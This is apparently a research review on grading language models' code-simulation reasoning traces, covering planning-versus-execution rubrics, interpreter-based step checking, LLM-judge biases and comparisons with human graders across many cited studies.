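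Compared with training on test results alone, TraceLift raised average accuracy on four code benchmarks from 52.3% to 54.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 32.5% to 34.5% for Llama3.1-8B, and from 65.9% to 68.3% for Qwen3-4B. Gains in mathematics ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points.

Without the uplift, and with the rubric score rewarded directly, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 51.6% on code, slightly less than when it was trained on test results alone. The difference is too small to show that the rubric did harm, since changing the number of executor attempts from three to five moved the average by 1.7 points. But the rubric score alone brought no visible benefit, which fits Oota and colleagues' finding that a plan can look good without leading to success.

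*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) deliberately altered the plans supplied to a language model, LLaDA, for solving problems. A plan with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, whereas a plan with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. The authors also classified 169 failures on grade-school mathematics by hand. In 59% of them the plan was right and the arithmetic was wrong, and in 16% the plan itself was misleading.

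Uplift depends on the executor as well as the trace. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, gave the same traces to seven models and measured the share of earlier mistakes that each model then corrected. On grade-school mathematics, the share ranged from 49% to 99% depending on which model received the traces, but only from 67% to 73% depending on which model had written them. A study that uses uplift to compare planners therefore needs to keep the executor fixed, and preferably to repeat the comparison with several.

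A code-simulation trace usually contains the answer, so an executor given the whole trace for f(10) could copy −7 from it. A researcher would first have to remove the calculations and leave only the strategy, much as Han and colleagues removed final answers and finished code from their traces. The test would then treat enumeration more fairly than the 1-to-5 rubric does, because "try every r from 2 to 8" would probably help most executors, while "try every r up to a million" would help none.

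### Handing the plan to an interpreter

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated execution errors without a judge. The researchers gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 types of algorithmic task, such as arithmetic, sorting and route-finding, and repeated the experiment three times. In one condition, the models reasoned in words, and in another, they wrote a Python program for the problem and simulated it themselves. The researchers then ran the same programs in Python.

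| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model reasons in words | 17.21% |
| Model writes a program and simulates it | 17.37% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.84% |

Python was right and the model wrong in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.61%. Python got the right answer in 48.84% of cases, so the models failed on about two-thirds of the working programs (33.08 ÷ 48.84). Writing a program instead of reasoning in words made almost no difference unless Python ran the program.

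Failures of the Python programs give a rough measure of planning errors. About 70% of the failures came from programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest were crashes, timeouts and syntax errors, and syntax errors are weak evidence about the plan.

The estimate of execution error has a weakness too. Each model wrote its program, simulation and answer in one reply, so it may sometimes have ignored the program and answered the problem directly. Tong and colleagues raise this possibility when they interpret the 1.61%. For the same reason, some of the 33.08% could be errors made in answering directly rather than in simulating the program.

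Most of these models are old, and the gap was smaller for newer ones. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% when it simulated its programs and 54.0% when Python ran them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.4% and 77.5%, but those figures cover only 158 and 138 of the 350 problems. Simulation gave Opus more correct answers (116) than running its programs in Python (107), so this comparison does not establish that Python was better.

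In ordinary code simulation, the question includes the program and the interpreter always runs it correctly, so swapping the executor only measures the model's accuracy. Swapping is more informative when the question has a hidden variable. For example, the model could write a short program that finds r from f(16) = 19 and then computes f(10). If Python printed −7 but the model's own simulation of that program gave 7, the error would be in execution.

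A program that tries every value of r would pass this test, even though the same strategy earns a 1 for planning under the rubric of Vashishtha and colleagues. But exhaustive search is a reasonable strategy when a computer will run the program, and the model might use a different one when it has to do the calculation itself. The test would therefore not measure the planning in the model's usual traces.

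### Grading execution only when the plan is right

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divided accuracy into two rates in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They sampled 64 solutions from each model for every problem in MATH-500, a set of mostly high-school mathematics problems. The plan grade is the share of solutions that contain all the essential steps. Among those solutions, the execution grade is the share that carry out the steps correctly. If 80 of 100 solutions contain all the essential steps and 60 of those 80 carry them out correctly, the plan grade is 80% and the execution grade is 75%.

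The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, first summarized the official solution as a list of steps without the calculations. It then received the problem, the full official solution, the summary and the model's attempt, and answered both questions in one reply. Because the judge could see the execution, a halo effect is still possible.

Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, found a valid plan for most problems. Execution improved much more with model size. Reinforcement learning also improved execution more than planning, and some evidence for this does not depend on the judge. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved many problems more reliably, but it solved no test problem that it had failed in every attempt before training.

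Vashishtha and colleagues found almost the opposite. Reinforcement learning gave their models the highest planning scores, but execution remained a major weakness. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The models in the mathematics study could already plan most solutions, so their planning had little room to improve, whereas models rarely used the preferred strategy on programs with a hidden variable.

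The conditional execution grade can also mislead. Suppose that training adds valid plans for 16 of the 20 solutions that lacked one, and the model executes 6 of these correctly. Correct solutions rise from 60 to 66, but the execution grade falls from 75% to 69% (66 of 96) because the new plans are for harder problems. A study that uses this measure should also compare execution on the problems that the model planned correctly before and after training.

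The paper includes randomly selected judgements, and in some of them the judge did not keep the two grades separate. The judge's instructions were to accept a plan even if the solution contained mathematical errors. In one example, it nonetheless rejected a plan because the solution used a wrong formula for the distance from a point to a plane. In another, it rejected a solution that tested a possible root by substitution, because the official solution used algebra.

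The execution grades have a similar problem. The paper defines an execution failure as an error that leads to a wrong final answer, but three of the five printed failures reached a correct final answer or conclusion, according to the judge's own comments. The judge failed one solution for describing the digits of 137/500 confusingly, although the solution correctly found that the last nonzero decimal digit is 4. Qin and colleagues write that the judge's labels closely matched human judgement, but they give no agreement figure.

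For code simulation, grading execution only when the plan passes would fix one fault of the 1-to-5 rubric. A trace that assumes r = 3 for no reason and happens to be right would fail on planning and receive no execution grade, instead of a 5. Matching each trace to a single official approach would work less well, because even the short function f has two reliable methods of solution. Qin and colleagues justify such matching by saying that high-school problems mostly have one. For code simulation, the judge would need a list of acceptable plans, or a general test such as whether the plan is certain to find every valid r.

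Researchers can also measure component skills with separate tasks. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tests whether models can reason forward about what a program does on an input, and backward to an input that would produce a different execution. On several text-manipulation tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted which parts of the program would run but could not find a valid alternative input. Other cases showed the reverse. This approach needs no judge, but it measures a model's general abilities and cannot show why a particular trace failed.

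### When planning and calculation are mixed

A grader can find the first error in a trace and label it, instead of dividing the trace into a plan and its execution. *ARCHER* (2026) assigns the first error to a phase, such as planning, using a tool, checking or answering, and records how far through the trace it occurs, so an error at step 8 of 10 has a position of 0.8. Labelling only the first error prevents one mistake from counting several times when later steps build on it. The grader still has to choose a label, though. If a trace of the program g derives 2r − k = 9 and then wrongly sets k = 10, it remains unclear whether this is a planning error.

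When traces have a regular format, a program can find the first error. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replayed 24,000 responses to search problems and sorted the first errors by the kind of step the model should have taken. Two kinds of step that require tracking the state accounted for 57% of the opportunities for error and 92% of the 5,318 first errors. The paper also divides errors by opportunities, so a longer trace does not look worse just because it has more steps. Free-form traces are harder to replay because a program must first identify which step each sentence describes.

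None of these methods helps much if the answer does not come from the written reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces in which models miscounted a set of items. In 434 of them, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contained no arithmetic, some contradicted the final answer, and others confirmed a number that appeared before any counting. The paper reports the same problem with correct answers. A grader of code-simulation traces should therefore record separately whether the answer follows from the written steps. Otherwise, a trace could receive a high execution score for a calculation that the model did not use.

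## Checking the judge against the running program

If a trace gives a variable the value 10 after the third pass of a loop, running the program shows whether that is right. A researcher can use such checks to test a judge's execution scores, or to produce those scores without a judge.

### Comparing a trace with the recorded states

This loop doubles a running total and adds the loop variable:

```
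total = 0
for i in range(1, 5):
    total = total * 2 + i
    print(i, total)
```

The `print` line logs the state after each pass, and the totals are 1, 4, 11 and 26. Suppose a trace of this program gives them as 1, 4, 10 and 24. Checking the trace takes four steps.

1. Run the program with logging, and store each value with the name of its variable and the pass it belongs to.
2. Extract the values that the trace claims.
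3. Align the two lists, so that the trace's `total` at i = 3 sits beside the program's `total` at i = 3.
4. Find the first divergence. Here it comes at i = 3, where the trace has 10 and the program has 11.

Extracting the values is usually the hardest part, because traces mix them with ordinary prose. *interwhen* (2026), a system that checks a model's reasoning while the model is still writing, divides the text at simple markers such as blank lines or the phrase "But wait", and uses a language model to extract values that are hard to parse. An extraction mistake looks exactly like a mistake in the trace, so someone should check a sample by hand. If a trace contains a self-correction, such as 10 changed to 11, the checker should compare the corrected value.

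Aligning by pass instead of by order matters because traces skip and repeat states. A trace that lists only 1, 11 and 26 contains no mistake, but comparing in order would match its 11 with the program's 4.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used this method on MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model gpt-oss-120b had to keep track of four large numbers through 64 rounds, calling small tools to do the arithmetic. A correct run takes 196 calls. Through one provider, the model produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished, and another 71 runs produced no fingerprint. The researchers compared the inputs of every call with the true record. They matched calls by round so that harmless repeats would not misalign the two.

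They also separated each new error from its consequences by putting the first wrong value into the real algorithm and letting it continue. In the loop above, this means replacing 11 with 10 after the third pass. The program then ends at 24, as the trace does, so the trace contains one mistake, and the 24 results from it.

Some of the MD5 failures came from skipped rounds rather than wrong arithmetic. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and no successful run did. Comparing values alone would show wrong numbers at round 48 but not the eight missing rounds, so a checker has to look for gaps as well as wrong values.

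### Which mistakes to count

The trace with 10 and 24 has two of its four states right. But 24 is what the loop should give when `total` is 10 and `i` is 4, so three of the four steps are right given the trace's own previous value. The rubric of Vashishtha and colleagues lowers the execution score for more mistakes. It does not specify whether this trace made one mistake or two, and the choice can reverse the order of two traces:

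| Totals in the trace | Final answer | States right | Steps right, given the previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 10, 24 | Wrong | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2, 6, 15, 34 | Wrong | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1, 4, 10, 26 | Right | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last trace makes two mistakes that cancel out. It is the best of the three when graded by states and the worst when graded by steps, so two judges could both follow the rubric and give it opposite rankings.

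Counting steps gives a better execution score than counting states, because each error counts once wherever it occurs. Counting states mostly measures how early the first error came. Grading by the final answer is even harsher on long programs. Pai and Xian point out that a model with 99% accuracy per step would get through 196 dependent steps without error only about 14% of the time.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) shows that a count of wrong states can be misleading. Code world models are language models trained to write out each command of a program and the state that results. Rahmani tested one on programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most failures began when the model wrote a command that was not the next one in the program, which made the later states wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the true command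 at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps, so the model could track the variables when it had the right commands. A checker should therefore record whether a trace moved to the right line separately from whether it calculated that line correctly.

To check whether a step follows from the trace's previous values, the checker sets the variables to those values and runs the next line. It can't rely on the record of the program's actual run, because after a wrong value the trace may correctly follow a branch that the program never took.

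After settling the count of wrong steps, a researcher can compare it with the judge's execution scores for a few hundred traces. A score of 5 for a trace with a wrong step is a missed error, and a lower score for a trace with none is a false alarm. Vashishtha and colleagues could have tested o4-mini this way, because all the programs in their four test sets run in Python.

Even a trace with no wrong steps can end in a wrong answer, for example by reaching 26 and reporting 62. After comparing each step's calculation with its claimed value, *VeryTrace* (2026) therefore asks a language model whether the conclusion follows from the earlier claims, assuming they are all valid.

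*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests the same link by editing the trace. One example program converts text to uppercase and adds an exclamation mark. Given "hi", the model's trace left the text in lowercase, and the model answered "hi!". The test then replaces the faulty state with the correct one, "HI", and has the model complete the answer again. A model that relies on its trace should now answer "HI!".

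### The mistakes in real traces

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues) contains the largest set of labelled code-simulation mistakes among the studies discussed here. The researchers took 427 Python programs from two benchmarks and chose 12 inputs for each: five regular ones, five edge cases such as empty lists or very large numbers, and two invalid ones that a model should recognise as such. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet predicted the results with 85% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input.

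The researchers examined only the failures. Three researchers independently marked the statement where the reasoning first departed from the real execution and noted why the trace as a whole went wrong. Three others reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report how often the first three agreed. All six then sorted the failures into nine categories. The published counts cover regular and edge-case inputs and total 1,400.

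The paper does not divide its categories into planning and execution, but most of them clearly belong to one:

| Category | Failures | Example | Score it should lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | Execution |
| Indexing | 127 | Takes the wrong slice of a list | Execution |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaches "aaayyyaba", reports "aaayyyaab" | Execution |
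| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaves out updates inside a loop | Unclear |
| Lack of verification | 99 | Takes 2,639 for a prime without checking | Unclear |
| Misread input | 97 | Mistakes the length of the input | Execution |
| Control flow | 89 | Treats a false condition as true | Execution |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Gets the result of an MD5 function wrong | Execution |
| Hallucination | 34 | Invents large numbers instead of calculating them | Unclear |

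Computation errors make up 48% of the total. The paper's text ranks control flow second, but its own counts put it seventh.

Three categories, covering 18% of the failures, are hard to classify as planning or execution. Skipped statements may be an oversight in execution or the result of a shortcut, which is a choice of strategy. Checking results can be part of a good plan or of careful execution. Invented numbers are wrong steps, but a model that stops calculating has also changed its method. Control-flow errors can also be ambiguous when they reflect a misunderstanding of the whole loop rather than one misjudged condition.

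No category is purely about planning, partly because the program already sets out the procedure in ordinary code simulation, so a model that follows it line by line has little to plan. The study also excluded every trace with a correct output, and a bad plan can produce one. For example, a trace that multiplies 1, 2 and 3 instead of adding them still gets 6. The counts therefore don't show that planning errors are rare.

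In this study, edge cases were a good source of faulty traces for testing a judge, because the models failed on them about twice as often as on regular inputs. Complicated code was a poorer source of failures. The programs that caused failures averaged 2.78 on a standard measure of branching, compared with 4.10 for the others.

Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a tool could repair computation errors. For 439 of these failures, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the step the model had miscalculated. They then gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the verified result, and asked it to continue. The number of failures fell to 181.

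This is probably close to the best a calculator could do, since people had already found the mistake and written the code. In the remaining cases, some models did not use the supplied result properly, and others made new mistakes or had followed a loop or branch incorrectly. So a trace with a computation error often has other weaknesses, and a judge that stops at the first error may rate it too high.

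### Correct outputs with wrong states

The trace with 1, 4, 10 and 26 would not appear in that taxonomy, because its output is right. Gao and colleagues looked for similar cases by questioning models about a program's intermediate values. They recorded real executions of programs for 60 problems, had language models write questions about the most error-prone steps, and had experts check the questions. With written reasoning, GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for all versions of the program on 88% of the problems, but it answered every question about intermediate states correctly on only 26%.

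These results are weaker evidence of bad simulation than they appear. With written reasoning, seven of the eight models answered between 63% and 68% of the state questions correctly, although their accuracy at predicting outputs varied widely. Such similar scores could mean that about a third of the questions are unclear or have wrong answers in the key, despite the expert check.

Another oddity in the scores without written reasoning is that the older Claude 3.7 got 62% of the state questions right, far more than GPT-5's 19%, but scored only 12% on the strict measure of output prediction. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 was so much worse at tracking variables. How GPT-5 responded to these questions may explain part of the gap.

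Checking the states in a model's own trace avoids both problems because it needs no separate questions. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read such traces, they found that a weak model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while two strong models very rarely did, though the programs may have been familiar to the models.

### Judging code without running it

Most measurements of how well judges perform without program states or an interpreter come from a related task, deciding whether code is correct.

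*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. Only one answer in each pair was correct, and the judge had to pick it without running any code. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 82.1% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models without extended reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored below 60%. In the task closest to code simulation, the judge was given a problem and two possible test cases and had to pick the one with the correct output. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 79.5% of the time.

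The researchers also had ten open models score code answers one at a time from 1 to 5, as with a planning or execution rubric. Depending on the model, 37% to 60% of the pairs of correct and wrong programs received tied scores. The judge QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong program higher in 7%. Its scores were therefore right 86% of the time when they differed, but almost half the pairs were tied. Ties may be less of a problem for execution scores, because two traces can differ in how many mistakes they contain, whereas a program either works or does not.

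Comparing answers in pairs avoids ties, but swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

Newer results point to a different weakness, rejecting correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models to judge, without running tests, whether programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs on two of the three benchmarks, but it rejected more of the correct ones. Claude 4.5 generally accepted no more than 6% or 7% of the buggy programs, but its false rejection rate was moderate to high.

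A judge with this tendency would give low execution scores to correct traces. It might still rank the models correctly if it were equally severe with all of them, but its scores would overstate how many mistakes they make. Comparing its judgments with the interpreter's program states would reveal this, because it would mark steps as wrong that match those states.

A high score from a judge also doesn't guarantee that the code works. In *DevBench* (2026), which tests how well models complete code, GPT-5.5 passed the most tests, but the judge scored it lower than Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5. The rubric covered relevance and helpfulness, so this result isn't evidence that the judge missed bugs, but it shows why an execution rubric needs to cover correctness explicitly.

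### Giving the judge an interpreter

He and colleagues cite a rise in agreement from below 42% to about 72%, which comes from an experiment in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used 310 difficult programming problems, each with a correct solution from the original dataset and an incorrect one by GPT-4. The judges, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had to pick the better solution. In the tool condition, a separate system ran the code, wrote tests when needed, and passed its conclusion to the judge.

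Without the tool, judges chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to choose GPT-4's solutions, possibly because these resembled their own writing. Part of the improvement therefore came from overcoming this bias, not from detecting bugs better. Measured against guessing, the gain is about 22 points instead of 30 or more.

However, the tool lowered agreement by up to 9% on easy coding problems, where GPT-4-class judges already agreed with the truth more than 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that running the code may have added noise. An unreliable tool can do harm when the judge would have been right without it.

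*3DCodeBench* (2026) used a more recent judge and found a similar benefit from showing it what a program produces. Models wrote code that builds 3D objects, and people compared the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them in 64.7% of cases when it saw images of the objects, and in 51.7% when it saw only the code. The judge could also call a tie or reject both, so guessing would score below 50%. Two other Gemini models also did better with images. The gain may not carry over to numerical states, because people were judging how the objects looked and the images therefore contained much of what the judge needed.

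Code simulation should suit tool use better than either of these tasks because the question already supplies the input, so one run gives the exact states and nobody has to invent tests. To keep the judge from simply matching final values, a program could do the comparison and give the judge only the steps that failed, along with the correct values. The judge would then decide what the comparison cannot settle, such as whether a missing state is a reasonable shortcut or a skipped statement.

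### Checking the strategy

Checking a trace against program states tests its steps but not its choice of strategy. In the f(16) = 19 example, a trace can solve for r, try all seven values or just assume r = 3, and reach −7 without any false values. Checking these traces with an interpreter would therefore give no reason to prefer one over the others.

Running the program can still test the result of a strategy. A researcher can run it with every permitted value of r and list the values that produce the observed output. Comparing that list with the trace shows whether the trace missed a valid value or accepted an invalid one, even when the final answer happens to be right. This check cannot catch the trace that assumed r = 3, because the assumption is true.

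In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) found a way to classify strategies automatically when the solution is a program. They collected Python programs that language models had written to solve mathematics problems, and defined six types of strategy. Three use mathematical knowledge: calling a library function, writing the same function from scratch, or using basic operations for a simple problem. The others are brute-force search, disorganized code, and returning an answer without working it out.

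The researchers trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a short series of tests to each program, using only counts of features such as function calls, loops and conditions, and unused variables. On 90 unseen programs, the tree matched the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a judge based on o3-mini. A typical mistake by o3-mini was to credit a program with some reasoning when it had only copied numbers from the question.

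The gap is about seven programs, and the tree had an advantage because it learned from 210 labelled examples, while o3-mini received only written descriptions. Still, the result shows that a fully repeatable method that needs little compute can recognise types of strategy about as well as a judge. Neither method assessed whether the programs were correct, and both were poor at spotting disorganized code, where the fault lies more in the meaning than in the structure.

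When people assigned one type to a whole program, they often disagreed. They then labelled each line and used a fixed rule to turn the line labels into a type for the program. On a sample of 50 programs, two people agreed on 93% of lines and on the type of every program. A planning score might become more reliable in the same way if graders first labelled each part of a trace, for example as solving an equation, testing a value or assuming one.

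A program could assign some of these labels from the values it has extracted. If a trace contains values of f(16) for r = 2, then 3, then 4, the program could label it as enumeration. A judge or a person would still have to decide whether enumeration was a sensible choice.

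## Comparing judges with human graders

An interpreter can check the steps of a trace, but people are needed to confirm that a judge has rated the strategy sensibly. The closest comparisons of judges with people come from related tasks, such as explaining faulty code and grading finished programs. The most thorough comparison concerns school essays.

### An expert re-grades twenty explanations

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested whether models can detect errors in code that simulates physical systems such as heat flow and waves. They made faulty copies of 32 working Python programs, for example by reversing a sign. The copies still ran but got the physics wrong. Two Gemini Flash models judged whether each program was valid and explained why.

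A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. In one case, a model blamed an unaltered calculation and missed a reversed sign. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the 488 explanations that accompanied a correct verdict of "invalid". The judge saw the valid program, the faulty one and a human-written note on the expected symptom. It reported whether the explanation named none, some or all of the real defects and whether it made false claims about the code.

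An expert then graded 20 randomly chosen explanations without seeing the judge's answers.

| Question | Expert and judge agreed | 95% interval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name none, some or all of the defects? | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Does it name at least one real defect? | 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Does it make a false claim about the code? | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

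Both disagreements about false claims concerned Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge flagged 6 of the model's 10 explanations and the expert flagged 4. Berman and colleagues conclude that the judge may slightly overstate this model's error rate, but two disagreements are too few to show this, because they would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

The 90% agreement on false claims is also weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it seems. Neither grader found a false claim in Gemini 3.7's ten explanations, and the expert found none in six of Gemini 2.5's ten, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the expert in 16 of the 20 cases. Agreement for Gemini 2.5 was 80%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 94% because there were only ten cases. Estimating a rate near 90% to within five points takes about 140 cases. Every explanation came with a correct verdict, so the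 check did not test how the judge treats sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

### Refining the anchors with people first

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, had people settle the anchors before calibrating a judge. Their benchmark grades the software that coding agents produce for real users' requests. The rubric has 11 criteria, such as whether the code runs and how readable it is, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The work had four steps:

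1. Experts chose the criteria and drafted the anchors, guided by the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of software to another.
2. Two annotators independently scored the same pieces of software and wrote down their reasons. The team revised anchors that had proved ambiguous, and repeated the exercise until it considered agreement high.
3. A third annotator examined the software together with both sets of scores and reasons, and set a final reference score.
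4. The judge applied the human rubric, but its scores did not match the reference well enough. The team then rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds, keeping the criteria, their weights and the reference scores fixed.

The judge's instructions became more detailed than the human graders', specifying what evidence to inspect, how to separate adjacent scores, and which criterion a defect belongs to. A planning and execution rubric also needs a rule for which criterion covers an ambiguous error, such as wrongly setting k = 10 in the While program.

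On 56 pieces of software, the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a criterion deserved more than 0. The figure for the human annotators was 92.9%, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace people. Unweighted kappa, calculated on all three scores, gives a much weaker result:

| Criterion | Two humans | Judge and humans | Judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
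| Code execution | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Meeting the request | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 11, weighted by importance | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The two results are compatible. The 93.0% figure doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 2, and if most of the software deserved more than 0, a judge could reach a high figure even if it was poor at telling which software deserved 0. Kappa also falls when scores vary little, and a judge that gave everything the same score would get exactly 0, the value reported for robustness. So the judge may be good at recognising outright failures, but it was poor at finer grades, and a 1-to-5 planning score requires even finer distinctions. The figures also appear to come from the software that the team used to tune the instructions, in which case agreement on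 new software could be lower.

### Grading beginners' programs

Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, compared two ways of using GPT-4 to grade short Java programs. In the direct method, GPT-4 applied a rubric covering syntax, logic, output and style. In the reverse method, it first fixed the program, classified each fix as minor or major, and then deducted marks. Another model had written the programs to imitate student work of three quality levels. These are the average scores out of 10:

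| Grader | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| GPT-4, direct | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4, reverse | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |

The paper states that the reverse method agreed more closely with human graders on moderate and good programs, but in its reported averages the direct method is closer at every quality level. The reverse method also graded more generously throughout, perhaps because a program looks better once the grader knows how to repair it. Errors on individual programs can cancel out in an average, so neither method's accuracy is certain.

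A judge of reasoning traces could still borrow the idea of fixing first, as another way to count each error only once.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Teaching assistants are an uncertain standard too. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), 28 people, in groups of four, each graded 40 introductory Java assignments with a shared rubric. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. One assignment appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

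Graders sometimes disagree because they value different things. Messer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Henderson and colleagues, in which 30 instructors graded two exam solutions that contrasted good reasoning with a correct result. Twelve graded the first solution higher, 13 graded the second higher, and five graded them equally. With separate scores for planning and execution, graders don't have to weigh one against the other, but they still have to agree on what makes a good plan.

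Disagreement among human graders limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose two equally reliable graders make independent errors and their scores correlate at ρ. A judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either grader at only √ρ. If ρ is 0.62, the limit is 0.79 against one grader and 0.91 against the average of three such graders. A very good judge can therefore match one grader better than a second grader does. A study needs at least two independent human graders to estimate the limit. Without them, a low correlation could come from errors by the judge or by the human grader.

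This problem mostly disappears for execution, where program states can replace human scores. Researchers with a limited budget for human grading should therefore spend most of it on planning.

### An audit of twelve judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audits language models with the methods that testing specialists use on human examiners. The study is pre-registered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. He uploaded them to a public repository only after the data collection, so the evidence for this order is his own records.

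The audit covers 2,377 essays from two public collections. The first has 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000 across five competencies. The second, ASAP, supplied 1,400 English essays in four sets, each scored by two trained raters. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every Portuguese essay three times. One then became unavailable, and the other eleven scored every English essay three times. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

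**Severity** varied widely among the judges. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would have made the judges look nearly interchangeable. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with 1% or less between the two trained raters. Some of that difference is expected because there were eleven judges and only two raters, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

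Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. Some judges compress the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low, which makes models look more alike than they are. Sunkavalli found clear compression on two of the four English sets, none on the third and the opposite pattern on the fourth. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct for average severity reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays only from 191 points to 160, because the judges and the human graders still disagreed about individual essays.

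The judges were much more reliable than accurate. Most gave fairly consistent scores when they graded an essay again, and averaging the repeated scores made them more stable but did not bring them closer to the human scores. A hundred runs of Sonnet 4.6 would produce a very precise average that was still about 189 points too low. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other.

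**Version changes** moved severity in all five comparisons:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a drop of 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted, which would have made such changes hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest took about 100.

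The size of these effects may not carry over to code simulation. Essays have no answer key, and the judges had to reply within 100 tokens, which left no room to explain their reasoning before scoring. The same judge's severity also differed between the two essay collections, so anyone grading traces has to measure it on traces. The method carries over more easily. Rescoring a fixed set of a few dozen traces whenever the judge changes would cost very little. The interpreter could provide the reference scores for execution, and people would provide those for planning.

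### The halo effect in a two-score rubric

A halo effect does the most harm to a rubric meant to keep two scores separate. For example, the earlier trace has a sound plan but ends in 3 − 10 = 7. If the judge gives the plan a 3 instead of a 5 because 7 is the wrong answer, it counts an arithmetic error as a planning error. Over many traces, the planning score would partly measure accuracy, and researchers might try to improve a model's strategy when its real weakness is calculation.

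The leak can also occur in the opposite direction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight", or overlooking broken reasoning because the final result is correct, among the known biases of judges. A judge with this bias could give too high a grade to a trace that assumes r = 3 and happens to be right.

In the scores that Vashishtha and colleagues published, accuracy rose with model size but planning scores did not, so their judge, o4-mini, can't simply have based its planning scores on the final answer. The answer could still have influenced those scores to a lesser degree.

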